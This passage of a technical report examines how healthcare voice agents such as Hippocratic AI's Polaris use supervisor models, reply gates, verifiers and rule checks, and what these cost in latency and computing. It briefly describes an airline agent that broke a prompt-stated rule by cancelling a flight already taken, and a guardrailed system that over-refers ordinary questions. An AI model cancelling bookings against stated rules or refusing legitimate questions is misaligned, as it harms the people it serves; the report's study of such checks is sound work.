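Hippocratic AI has kept the basic arrangement and enlarged it. The patent post names three medication engines, for overdoses, disallowed over-the-counter drugs and identifying medicines, and mentions 16 others. Mukherjee reports over twenty support models in *Polaris 2.0*, and by 2026 Mukherjee and colleagues count more than thirty "supervisor models" in Polaris 4. In the conference talk *200 Million Patient Interactions Later*, Muppalla (2026) describes one central model and thirty specialists on every call. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* page gives that version's total size.

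| Version | Supporting models | Parameters in the whole system | Parameters in the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | eight specialists described | over 1 trillion | 70 to 100 billion |
| Polaris 2.0 | over twenty | over 3 trillion | – |
| Polaris 4 | over thirty | – | 300 billion |
| Polaris 5.0 | thirty | over 5 trillion | 700 billion |

The number of supporting models seems to have levelled off at around thirty, while the primary model more than doubled in size between Polaris 4 and 5.0. The counts of supporting models aren't strictly comparable, because a single specialist in 2024 could contain several models.

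Information from the specialists mostly reaches the patient as described in Algorithm 1. Muppalla, who runs AI engineering at the company, gives the example of a patient who mentions ibuprofen. All the specialists run in parallel, and each first quickly checks whether the conversation is relevant to it. Most stop there, but the medication specialist continues and passes its information to the central model, which uses it, along with the goal of the call and the conversation so far, to steer the reply.

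The 2024 design allowed for specialists that work in the background and deliver their results on a later turn, but the reported work concentrated on those that act on the current turn. It left for the future jobs that can take an unpredictable amount of time, such as checking interactions among many prescriptions or finding a patient an affordable way to pay for medicines. Polaris 4 runs both kinds of specialist. Some give guidance for the next reply, and others do slower "deep thinking" that can pause the agent and verify something before a sensitive action. The paper calls this second group asynchronous, although the agent does wait for them when it is paused.

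Tasks are more likely to go stale when specialist models work in the background. A warning about a drug interaction may arrive two turns after the patient has stopped talking about medicines, and the system must then decide whether to return to the subject. It should return if the interaction is serious, so deleting tasks by age alone would be dangerous. The deletion rules also need some measure of importance.

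The 2026 paper also argues that one language model, however capable, is a single point of failure. The message-passing design still has this weakness, because everything the patient hears comes from the primary model. Even if thirty specialists find thirty problems, each correction still has to pass through that model.

The company appears to have partly changed this in Polaris 5.0, according to a more recent account. In *Voice, Safety, and Latency*, Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri (2026) write that some supervisors are now "hard gates" that block unsafe outputs, such as incorrect medication guidance, while others intervene on later turns. Such a gate would add the step that Algorithm 1 lacks. If it works as described, it would stop a wrong digoxin dose from reaching the patient even if the primary model ignored its task. Muppalla and colleagues don't say how many supervisors are gates or what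 the agent says when one blocks a reply. They say coordination is the hard part, since several models must judge the same moment and settle their disagreements without delaying the call.

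## How can a model check a reply, an action or a record before it does harm?

Hippocratic AI has published few details of its hard gates. Two text-based research systems, one from Google and one from Virginia Tech, show more fully how a reply gate works and how hard it is to measure what the gate adds.

### Screening a reply for medical advice

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Because giving a patient a diagnosis or treatment plan is a regulated activity, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. g-AMIE takes the patient's history, gives no individual medical advice, and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor who reviews the case afterwards. Hippocratic AI sets a similar "non-diagnostic"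 limit for its own agents.

Vedadi and colleagues define individual advice as any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, whether the recommendation is for a medicine, a test, a referral or a change of habits. The dialogue model's instructions forbid such advice, but the designers didn't trust instructions alone, because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may give in. A second agent therefore reads every draft before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, the system revises the draft, with a limit of three revisions per turn to keep the patient from waiting too long.

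This guardrail agent is a general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a long prompt that contains the definition and many examples. For the test, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed with one another 80% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues built the final labels from the two students who agreed most, and the model matched those labels on 95.96% of turns.

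That figure is probably too high, because the team tuned the prompt on the same conversations and excluded the student who disagreed most. Even if it is right, a 4% error rate over about 13 turns per conversation means roughly one wrong verdict in every two conversations. Some of those verdicts would cause a needless revision and others would let advice through, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

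The main study borrowed the format of a medical school exam in which actors play patients. Each actor went through the same scenario three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE. The actors' scripts for the 60 scenarios included questions about their diagnosis. Independent doctors then rated the transcripts.

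The raters found no individual advice in 90.0% of g-AMIE's consultations, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the doctors. g-AMIE's six lapses were mild. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The raters thought that none of its consultations *definitely* contained advice, compared with 5% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' and 15% of the doctors'.

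Only one doctor rated each consultation for advice, and the students' disagreements suggest that a second rater could easily have changed the 90% figure by several points. The comparison is also a little unfair to the doctors, who normally do give diagnoses and had no training in withholding them. The main gap on the question of redundancy is that the study never tested the dialogue model with its instructions alone. g-AMIE's guardrail was on in every consultation, so it may have caught dozens of lapses or almost none.

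The guardrail also checks for only one fault, so it could do nothing about questions that g-AMIE failed to ask. Each scenario came with a list of ten warning symptoms to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. That was more than either group of clinicians covered, and a good doctor wouldn't ask about all ten.

Google has since tried AMIE on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 people by text before an urgent care visit while a doctor watched each chat live. The doctors never had to stop a chat. But this version told patients about possible diagnoses, and its published design includes no guardrail agent, so the trial is evidence about the model under human supervision, not about the guardrail agent.

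### Two scores and a release rule

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers patients' written questions, with a check before and after each answer.

A small language model called the controller first sorts the question into one of six risk categories, such as requests for a prescription, and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important information is missing, it can ask the patient multiple-choice questions. Ordinary code then turns the category and the signs into instructions, and GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that must follow them.

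Two evaluators, both built on a small Llama model, score the answer from 1 to 5. One scores the clinical risk if the patient acts on it, using a scale adapted from the international standard for risk in medical devices. The other scores the risk that the answer contains false claims or faulty reasoning. The system releases the answer only if

clinical risk ≤ 2 and factual risk ≤ 2

The two scores can come apart. An answer that blamed migraines on an invented hormone pathway scored 2 for clinical risk, since nobody would come to much harm by believing it, but 3 for factual risk, so the system sent it back. GPT-4o-mini gets the evaluators' objections and up to three chances to revise. If the answer still fails, the patient receives a refusal and a suggestion to see a professional. (The whole process averages 13.8 seconds per question, far too long for a phone call.)

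Nasarian and colleagues tested the system on 466 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. GPT-4o-mini committed a safety violation in 19.7% of its answers on its own, and in 2.8% when it followed the controller's instructions. The evaluators did not contribute to this drop, so it is evidence for guiding a model before it replies, as the Polaris specialists do. Violations fell most in absolute terms on prescription requests, from 57.7% to 11.3%.

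The evaluators' contribution is much less clear. On the same questions, the full system released 98.7% of its answers and blocked 1.3%, or about six. The controller test had left about 13 answers with violations. If the two runs were similar, the gate let through about half of the unsafe answers, even if every answer it blocked was unsafe. The paper presents the 98.7% as the share of answers fit for patients, but this figure is based on the evaluators' own scores, so any unsafe answer they missed counts as a success.

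The ablation, which used 200 questions with planted false answers, also had an odd result. The system revised 60.5% of its answers with the factual evaluator alone, but only 0.5% with both evaluators. Because the second evaluator adds a condition for release, it should cause at least as many revisions, and Nasarian and colleagues don't explain why it caused so many fewer.

A separate test of the factual evaluator is easier to interpret. The evaluator would rate a random false answer as riskier than a random true one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was good at spotting fabricated mechanisms but weaker on plausible-sounding errors, which patients are also least likely to notice.

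Appropriate refusals rose from 82.4% to 98.9%, which is an improvement because a refusal was usually the right answer to these questions. The paper reports no equivalent figure for ordinary questions, though Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system sends too many low-risk questions to a professional.

The CareGuardAI paper's opening example shows how this can make an answer less useful. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The answer from GPT-4o-mini alone is that she should ask her doctor, and that doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) but usually advise against regular or high doses. The paper scores this answer 4 for clinical risk. CareGuardAI replaces it with a statement that aspirin is sometimes used and sometimes risky, and a referral to her obstetrician or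 midwife. The first answer is arguably better, and a phone agent that gave answers like the second would be hard to fault but of little use to callers.

### Checking that the appointment exists

A checker can verify a booking more conclusively than a risk score, because the appointment is either in the scheduling system or it isn't.

In Polaris, a layer of software carries out actions such as booking a visit, transferring a call or sending a text message. It checks the inputs before each action and the result afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues add a set of verifiers, some rule-based and some model-based, that follow the agent's actions during the call. When the agent offers an appointment slot, the verifiers confirm that it exists. If the agent claims a booking that the scheduler doesn't have, the system can repair the mismatch while the patient is still on the line.

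The company's main safety measure here is how often the agent tells a patient that it has booked an appointment when it hasn't. Across thousands of audited interactions this happened 0.49% of the time, and with the verifier switched on the rate fell to 0.13%. In 10,000 such interactions, that would be 13 invented bookings instead of 49. In the notation used earlier for redundancy, the verifier's failure rate is

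*q* = 0.13 / 0.49 ≈ 0.27

so it catches nearly three invented bookings in four. Few other figures for Polaris come as close to showing that a second check catches what the first model gets wrong, since this one follows a single, well-defined error with the checker off and on. It would be stronger if the paper gave the number of interactions and explained how the two groups compare. Five thousand interactions at 0.49% would contain only about 25 invented bookings.

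A check against a database misses a quarter of the errors. One possible reason is that the system must first recognise that the agent has made a claim. "I've booked you in for Thursday" is easy to recognise, but a patient may also take "that's all sorted for you" as a confirmation, and a rule that looks for a day and a time would find nothing to check in it.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that models reviewing finished calls caught the remaining 0.13% within minutes, so staff had time to phone the patient back. This works well if the patient answers, but someone who believes they already have an appointment has little reason to return a missed call.

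The full constellation also cuts the primary model's error rate on bookings from 13.7% to 0.1%, a much larger improvement. The 13.7% presumably includes other mistakes besides invented appointments. If the two sets of figures are even roughly comparable, the live verifier accounts for only a small part of that drop, and most of it came from whatever had already lowered the rate to 0.49%.

### Policy answers and forms

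When a caller asks whether an insurance plan covers a walking frame, Polaris searches the plan's documents for relevant passages. It then uses two language models as verifiers. The first discards irrelevant passages before they can mislead the primary model. The second, the reply gate mentioned earlier, checks the draft against the remaining passages.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that 0.01% of answers in offline tests contained invented content, and that the agent quoted policies with 99.4% accuracy. If both figures describe similar questions, most of the wrong answers were not inventions. An agent can accurately quote the clause next to the right one, and a verifier that compares the draft with the retrieved text will find nothing wrong. The company trained its search model to tell closely related clauses apart, which addresses this problem during retrieval. The paper doesn't give the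 rate of invented content without the verifiers, so we can't tell how much they reduced it.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a text system for patients who have left hospital, which applies a similar restriction to medicines. The model may only give doses listed in the patient's active prescriptions, and may not calculate or convert them. The system flags unsupported statements for review or removal. With the Lasix patient, such a model could repeat that the prescription is for 80 mg once a day, but wouldn't be allowed to calculate that two 40 mg doses come to the same total.

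A mistake in a form reaches the clinic's staff, often after the patient has hung up. During a Polaris call, one component works out which scripted question the patient is answering and extracts the value for the matching field. It reads only the most recent part of the conversation, so that a remark about swelling isn't recorded under breathlessness. For names, phone numbers, email addresses, drug names and dates, the agent reads the value back and records it only if the patient confirms it.

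After the call, a second process rereads the whole transcript and extracts every field again, with the evidence for each value. It doesn't rely on how the live component matched answers to questions. A final step compares the two versions and either chooses a value or marks the field as unresolved. Suppose a patient gives her own phone number and, ten minutes later, asks the clinic to use her daughter's. The live component may have moved on to other questions by then, but the second process can find both numbers in the transcript.

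To check the results, the company had people review every form field in a random 2.5% of real calls over two periods in late 2025. The reviewers corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in the other. At least one field was wrong in 0.58% and 0.44% of the calls, respectively. In 60% of the calls with an error, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software rather than the form model.

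The audit's error rates are low, and a random sample of live calls is better evidence than an offline test. But these rates cover only the finished record. Without the live version's error rate, we can't tell how many mistakes the second reading corrected. The paper's summary reports that the full constellation reduces the primary model's error rate on forms from 15.0% to 0.5%. The 0.5% is close to the share of calls with an error, so it may be a rate per call, while the audit's smaller figures are rates per field.

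### When a fixed rule is enough

Polaris uses rules for some checks and language models for others. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the written safety and security requirements from three tests of AI agents, which covered customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements without a language model, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to an action.

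When these enforceable requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. One airline agent cancelled a flight that the passenger had already taken. Enforcing the requirements in code eliminated these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action gives the agent clear feedback, so it tries a safe alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

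The 74% figure won't carry over directly to phone calls with patients because it covers requirements that someone had already written down precisely. Most safety tests don't have such requirements. Of 80 that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify. For example, it is reasonable to ask an agent to notice if the patient is getting worse, but code can't enforce that.

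For the mistakes that matter on a clinical call, the work divides roughly like this:

| Subject | A rule or lookup can settle | A language model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | whether the scheduler has it, and for what time | whether the agent's words amounted to a promise; whether a routine visit is soon enough |
| Dose | whether two stated doses match | which medicine the patient means by "the little white one" |
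| Identity | whether the date of birth matches the record | whether a remark reveals something private |
| Insurance policy | whether a quotation matches the document word for word | whether a paraphrase follows from it |
| Form | whether a phone number has the right number of digits | which of two conflicting answers the patient meant |
| Medical advice | whether the reply names a drug on a forbidden list | whether a suggestion amounts to individual advice |
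| Emergency | whether the patient used a listed phrase | whether several mild complaints add up to danger |

A lookup is only as reliable as the record it uses. If the chart still shows last month's dose, the check will wrongly correct a patient who is taking the new one. A judge model may be inconsistent, passing a reply one time and failing the same reply another time.

Rules can also miss things, especially when they have to interpret speech. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a scheduling agent built for research that patients can use by text or voice. Before passing a message to the language model, CareConnect checks it against fixed English and Arabic patterns for emergencies and for requests for a diagnosis or medical advice. If a pattern matches, the agent bypasses the model and sends a prepared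 reply. The booking code also ties each slot's identifier to a particular clinician, so the agent can't book a slot it has made up.

Hasan and colleagues describe the filter as a deterministic guarantee. In 150 simulated safety scenarios, the system did the right thing 96.0% of the time, so it failed in about six. The filter guarantees the response only when a patient's words match one of its patterns. It will probably catch "chest pain", but it may miss a patient who says that an elephant is sitting on her chest and pass her to the scheduling model. The advantage of a rule is that engineers can reproduce such a failure and add the missing phrase, though they can't list every phrase in advance.

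In some designs, a model interprets the text and code decides the verdict. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken claims about law and medicine. A language model restates the claim, picks and quotes one rule from a retrieved set, and judges whether the claim matches the rule. Code then derives the verdict from that judgement. If the model can't cite a rule, the system abstains. The system correctly classified 87.8% of 148 claims about allergies. On 141 legal claims it made five serious errors, compared with 20 for the same model without retrieved rules.

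An error rate of one in eight on allergy claims is still too high for a gate that works unsupervised. But because the model has to quote, a person can see afterwards which rule it relied on, which is harder when a judge returns only a score.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that translates a written policy into executable rules once, then holds back every draft reply and action until it passes them. The system also lists each of the user's requests and checks the list before the assistant may claim success. A similar check might catch an unfinished job in a clinical agent. If a patient asked the agent to move a visit and renew a prescription, and it moved the visit and then said everything was done, the check would find the renewal still on the list.

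The in-car system also checks its revised drafts, since a revision can introduce a new mistake. Any gate that rewrites replies has this risk. For example, a model told to remove a diagnosis from a sentence might also remove the advice to call an ambulance.

### What other makers have published

Other companies that sell healthcare voice agents have published much less than Hippocratic AI, and the systems they describe rely more on restricting the agent than on having several models check it.

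Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Amazon Connect Health in March 2026, with voice agents that confirm a patient's identity, verify insurance and book visits. According to AWS's *How We Built Healthcare AI You Can Trust*, each agent follows a decision tree and must meet set conditions before it moves to the next step. Each step has its own guardrails and reasons for handing the call to a person. Separate filters screen the model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, attempts to bypass the identity check, and insurance fraud. After three failed attempts at a task, the agent transfers the patient to a human.

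In tests with simulated patients, these agents successfully completed 92.3% of identity checks, 88.5% of insurance checks and 78.2% of scheduling tasks. AWS doesn't report how often the guardrails caught a mistake, or how often the agent claimed to have booked a visit when it hadn't.

Amazon also has a health assistant on its shopping website, which it doesn't present as a phone agent. In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, an executive says it has subagents, "inspectors auditors and judges". The phrase suggests something like a constellation but gives no detail about what any of the parts do.

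Infinitus, which automates healthcare phone calls, restricts its agent more tightly. The company's *Safety by design or by testing* explains that the language model interprets what the other person said and then chooses from a fixed set of approved actions. If the agent has to give a patient's date of birth, the model selects that action and code fetches the date from a database. The model never writes the date, so it can't get the digits wrong, but it can still choose the wrong action.

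The company argues that testing alone can't make an agent safe, because a model that handles 500,000 test calls perfectly may fail on the next one. That is correct, but if the test calls resembled real ones, the model's true failure rate would probably be below six in a million. The weak point is the assumption that they do, which Infinitus also questions.

Limiting a model to approved actions works better for collecting a date of birth than for discussing why someone has stopped taking their tablets. It also requires a text-based model, with choices that code can intercept. Infinitus expects the field to move towards models that take in and produce speech directly, and says it is still researching validator and checker models for those systems.

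## How much time and computing do the checks take?

When a voice agent is slow to respond on a phone call, the patient hears silence. People in conversation usually answer each other within a few hundred milliseconds, and Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) put the limit for a comfortable pause at about a second. After that, callers tend to interrupt or lose interest. Interruptions can make agents skip questions and drop advice, so a check that slows the agent can cause some of the mistakes it is supposed to prevent.

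### The budget for one reply

With the typical figures from the 2026 paper, the formula for time to first audio looks like this:

150–300 ms (end-of-turn detection and final transcript) + 500 ms (language model's first words) + 100–200 ms (first synthesised sound) + playback delay

= 750–1,000 ms + playback delay

At the fast end, about 250 milliseconds remain before the pause reaches a second, and at the slow end none remain. The telephone network, any database lookup and every check that the reply must wait for have to fit in that time. The 500-millisecond target is for the median, so even a system that meets it will take longer on half of its replies.

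Polaris 4's primary model slightly beat the target, with a median of 400 milliseconds. If speech processing took the usual time, patients should have heard a reply after 650 to 900 milliseconds. But Hippocratic AI's product page gives a time to first audio of 2.1 seconds for Polaris 4.0 and 1.5 seconds for Polaris 5.0. The typical stages therefore leave more than a second of Polaris 4's delay unexplained. The primary model may have been waiting for specialists or a database, or the system may have waited longer to be sure the patient had finished. The paper's main results give no comparable figure for the full constellation, so it is unclear how much of the extra second was due to checking.

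When Hippocratic AI (2026) launched Polaris 5.0, it said the system's 1.5-second delay was the lowest of any healthcare voice system that meets clinical safety thresholds. That may be true, but the delay is 50% longer than the pause the company's own researchers recommend.

For Polaris 6 Ultra, Pennic reports a "time-to-first-sentence" of 278 milliseconds. This is probably the time the model needs to produce a sentence, before any speech processing. If so, it should be compared with the 400 milliseconds, not the 1.5 seconds.

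### A spoken sentence can't be withdrawn

Software that answers in writing can hold a draft until a checker has read all of it. If the draft is wrong, the software can replace it before the patient sees it.

A voice agent keeps its delay short by starting to speak while the model is still writing. If a gate has to check the complete reply, the agent can't start speaking until the model has finished writing and the gate has checked the result. On the slowest 1% of requests in a speed test, Polaris 4's primary model needed about 118 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a reply of 40 tokens (about 30 words) takes 4.7 seconds to write, before the gate starts its check. Most replies would be much faster, but the wait grows with the length of the reply.

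A gate can check and release one sentence at a time, which shortens the wait but leaves less text to base each decision on. It might pass "You can take ibuprofen for that," and the patient might then interrupt before hearing the sentence that limits this advice to patients with healthy kidneys.

Once the patient has heard a wrong dose, the agent can only add a correction. The patient has then heard two doses and may have written down the wrong one.

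CareGuardAI took an average of 13.8 seconds per written question, about 28 times the half second available to a phone agent's language model. A person could say about 35 words in 13.8 seconds. Nearly every question needed only one pass, so repeated revision doesn't explain the delay.

Some of the delay comes from the set-up. Nasarian and colleagues ran the controller and both evaluators on a single graphics processor in Google's cloud, and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, which would take a very long time to say on the phone. Better hardware and shorter answers would reduce the delay a great deal. The stages would still have to run one after another, because the evaluators can't score an answer until GPT-4o-mini has finished it.

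### One after another, side by side, or in the background

Suppose a reply needs three checks that take 100, 150 and 300 milliseconds. The delay depends on how the designers arrange them:

- One after another: 100 + 150 + 300 = 550 ms.
- In parallel: 300 ms, the time of the slowest.
- In the background: no added delay, but the result can affect only a later turn.

The first two arrangements are synchronous, because the reply waits for the checks. The third is asynchronous.

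A check that runs in sequence can be worth the delay if it is quick and seldom needed. When Polaris's speech recogniser transcribes a single word, another model compares words that sound similar, such as "no" and "now" or "five" and "fine", and picks the one that best fits the conversation. This adds 100 milliseconds, but only to one-word answers. Mukherjee and colleagues credit it with cutting errors on them from 2.4% to 0.2%, though the company also replaced its speech recogniser over the same period, which may explain part of the improvement.

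Parallel checks save time, but the slowest one sets the pace. If each of 20 checks misses its deadline 1% of the time, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one is late is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each of 20 checks independently misses its deadline on 1% of turns, about 18% of turns will be late, or about 11 turns in a 60-turn call. With 30 checks, 26% of turns would be late. To keep late turns to 1% with 20 checks, each check could miss its deadline only about once in 2,000 turns.

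In practice, checks that share an overloaded server tend to be late together, so delays affect fewer turns than if they were independent. In the extreme case, all 20 checks would be late on the same 1% of turns, and the agent would have to either wait or proceed without any checks on those turns.

How the agent handles a late check matters as much as how often checks are late. Algorithm 1 in the 2024 report by Mukherjee and colleagues waits for every specialist with no time limit, so one stalled specialist would leave the patient in silence. With a time limit, the agent would answer promptly but without that specialist's advice. A sensible compromise would be to set the limit by risk, so that the agent waits for the dosage evaluator but not the nutrition specialist.

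The pre-emption mode in the 2024 report avoids most of this wait because the primary model starts its reply immediately and starts over only if a specialist adds a task. The specialists add no delay on an ordinary turn, but when a patient mentions a second digoxin tablet, the patient waits for the specialist and then for a second attempt at the reply. The longest delays therefore occur on the turns where checking matters most, and a median over all turns does not show them.

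### What the patient hears before a background warning

A background check doesn't delay the conversation, but the agent keeps talking before the check is finished. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, mentions that another doctor has just prescribed an antibiotic. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. A model takes eight seconds to compare the new drug with all her other prescriptions.

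About a second after she stops speaking, the agent tells her it is good she is getting the infection treated and she should finish the course. It then asks whether her ankles are swollen. The reply takes perhaps ten seconds to say, so the warning arrives while the agent is still talking. If the system writes one reply per turn, the agent can't use the warning until the patient has answered the question about her ankles. If that was the last question on the list, the call may end before the agent can correct its advice.

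Designers can reduce this risk by combining a fast check with a slow one. A quick detector identifies the new medicine and instructs the primary model not to comment on it yet, while the slower model checks for interactions. Hippocratic AI has moved roughly in this direction by adding "deep thinking" models to Polaris 3.0, which check labs, medicines and escalations again "offline". When such a model pauses the agent, as in Polaris 4, the delay returns, but only where the designers consider it worthwhile.

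### Making the checks cheaper

Four techniques reduce the work enough to run this many models during a call, but each can introduce errors or new weak points.

Selective activation, the division of a specialist into a detector and an evaluator, saves computing because the evaluator seldom runs. If the detector costs one unit of computing and the evaluator costs five, and the evaluator is needed on one turn in ten, the average cost per turn is

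1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 units

instead of five. Selective activation also makes late turns less likely. If only three evaluators run on a given turn, and each is late 1% of the time, at least one is late on about 3% of such turns.

The drawback is that the evaluator can't catch errors that the detector misses. If each catches 98% of the errors it receives, together they catch only about 96%. The support models in the first Polaris, including its detectors, all had between 50 and 100 billion parameters, so much of the saving probably came from their short, structured outputs rather than from small size.

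A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Storing each in 8 bits instead of 16 halves both the memory the model needs and the data the processor must fetch for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 70. In 2024, Hippocratic AI ran nearly all of its specialist models in 8 bits but kept the primary model and the dosage evaluator in 16. That caution seems reasonable, since a rounding error that changed a dosage rating from HIGH to CORRECT could harm someone.

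Mukherjee describes a wider move to 8 bits with Polaris 2.0. The company used samples of each model's training data to choose how to round that model's numbers. The newest chips support 4 bits, and DigitalOcean's *Hippocratic AI*, a customer story from one of the company's cloud providers, credits the 4-bit format with faster replies and more capacity. Those are measures of speed, and the company would have to run the same medical tests at each precision to find out whether the rounding also changes a checker's verdicts.

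Pruning removes parts of a model that contribute little. Polaris 4's primary model began as Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Earlier research found that the upper layers of large models often add little to their predictions. Hippocratic AI's engineers therefore removed some of those layers and trained the remaining 300 billion parameters further to make up for the loss. The smaller model handled 14.31 requests per second, compared with 10.96 for the original. On the slowest 1% of requests, the time per token fell from 267 to 118 milliseconds.

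The second improvement matters more on the phone. At an ordinary speaking pace, a token takes about 300 milliseconds to say. The original model took 267 milliseconds to generate each token, so a small delay would have left a gap in the middle of a sentence.

These measurements don't show how many phone calls a server can handle. Dividing the tokens by the requests gives an average of about 200 input tokens and 213 output tokens per test request, whereas a phone agent reads thousands of tokens and replies with a few dozen. Mukherjee and colleagues say the pruned model performs as well as the original.

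Reusing stored computation saves the most time on long calls. Before a model writes a reply, it processes the text it has been given and, for each token, calculates values it will need for writing. If it discards these values after each reply, it must process the whole conversation again on the next turn, and the delay grows as the call goes on.

Polaris keeps the values in the processor's memory and sends every turn of a call to the same machine. On the first turn the model processes an average of 2,450 tokens. On later turns 96.4% of the text has already been processed, so the model processes only about 128 new tokens. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that this cuts the processing time from 450 milliseconds to 25. Without it, processing the prompt would take up nearly all of the model's half second.

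The first turn doesn't benefit from this. Scheduling calls start with more than 8,500 tokens of appointment slots and doctors' details, which would take about a second and a half to process at the same rate. The system can avoid that delay by loading common text before the call, as Polaris has done since version 2.0. Because each call stays on one machine, another machine has to process the whole conversation from the start if the first one fails. To catch failures early, the system tests every machine every five seconds.

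This technique also limits how specialists can pass messages. Stored values usually stay valid only up to the first change in the text. Adding a specialist's task near the top of the prompt, or deleting an old one, means the model must process everything after that point again. Adding tasks at the end takes much less computing. A system that changes the primary model's prompt on every turn therefore needs some care to stay fast.

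### What the remedies have gained

Two of the company's suppliers, Modular and DigitalOcean, have also published results. Modular makes software for running models. DigitalOcean's *Hippocratic AI Scales to 10 Million Patient Calls at 99.9% Clinical Safety* describes a move to newer NVIDIA chips.

| Change | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the primary model | 31% more requests per second; 56% less time per token on the slowest 1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
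| Reusing stored computation | about 450 ms down to 25 ms to process the prompt (estimated) | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| New speech recogniser | 15.7% less delay on average; up to 3.1 times faster on the slowest 1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Polaris 4 as a whole, compared with Polaris 2.0 | 40% less delay on the slowest 1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| New serving software | 22% less delay on average; 30% less on the slowest 1% | Modular |
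| Newer chips | prompt processing twice as fast; about 30% more work per server | DigitalOcean |

The gains overlap and are measured from different starting points, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. The suppliers' figures come from marketing material. The improvements on the slowest 1% of turns are more useful than the averages, because a patient has about a 45% chance of meeting at least one such turn in a long call of 60 turns, if delays are independent.

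### More models, and larger ones

Hippocratic AI has used much of the time it saved to run a bigger system.

| Version | Supporting models | Parameters in the whole system | Parameters in the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 (March 2024) | 13 described | over 1 trillion | 70–100 billion |
| Polaris 2.0 | over 20 | over 3 trillion | six times as many as in 1.0 |
| Polaris 3.0 (March 2025) | 21 | 4.2 trillion | 400 billion |
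| Polaris 4 (November 2025) | over 30 | 4.1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Polaris 5.0 (April 2026) | 30 | 5 trillion | 700 billion |
| Polaris 6 Ultra (November 2026) | 30, plus 142 monitors | 7.4 trillion | 671 billion |

The whole system's parameter count has grown about sevenfold in under three years. In most versions, the primary model has only about a tenth of the parameters, and the models that support it have the rest. Between Polaris 5.0 and Polaris 6 Ultra, the total rose by 2.4 trillion, although the number of specialists stayed the same and the primary model didn't grow. Either the specialists grew from an average of about 140 billion parameters to more than 220 billion, or the new total includes the monitors.

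The total parameter count is a better guide to how much memory the system needs than to how much computing each turn takes, because some support models do not run on every turn. Mukherjee wrote this about Polaris 2.0, and more recent accounts agree. Hippocratic AI's chief executive, Munjal Shah, later said of Polaris 3.0 in NVIDIA's *Hippocratic AI Brings Empathy Inference to Modern Healthcare*, "We're running 4.2 trillion parameters each time, so we use up a ton." He was probably counting every model that has to be ready to run.

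Keeping all the models loaded is expensive because they need so much memory. At 8 bits per parameter, 4.2 trillion parameters take up 4.2 terabytes. The NVIDIA H200 processors that Hippocratic AI was using hold 141 gigabytes each, so one copy of the system would fill about 30 of them before storing any data about a call. Many calls can share that copy, so the cost per call depends heavily on how many calls share it.

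Restarting whenever a patient pauses mid-sentence also wastes computing. A turn detector that waits longer would avoid some of this, but it would delay every reply.

### Price and cost

The best public figure is the price a hospital pays, which is different from what the developer spends to provide the call. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Hippocratic AI* that the company charges $9 per agent-hour and bills only for time spent with patients. That figure may be out of date, since Hippocratic AI (2026) announced "Lower Pricing" with Polaris 6 Ultra. The company's listing on AWS's marketplace shows no public rate, and customers negotiate their own.

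Hippocratic AI reported that its average call grew from 5.5 to 9.5 minutes with the features in Polaris 3.0, and took this as a sign that patients were more engaged. At $9 an hour, the price of an average call would rise from about 83 cents to $1.43.

Prices don't show what the extra models cost to run, because a young company may sell below cost to win customers and a mature one may charge far more than it spends on computing.

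NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Cut AI Costs by up to 10x* gives figures from outside healthcare that allow a very rough estimate of the cost. One provider's cost of running a large open model fell from 20 cents per million tokens to 10 cents with newer chips, and to 5 cents with 4-bit numbers.

The caching figures for Polaris imply that a typical later turn involves about 3,500 tokens. A model that processed all of them afresh on each of 60 turns would process about 210,000 tokens. If 31 models did so, reading would cost between 33 cents and $1.30 per call at those rates. If all 31 reused stored computation as well as the published figures suggest, that cost would fall to between 2 and 6 cents. A 20-minute call would bring in $3 at the $9 hourly rate.

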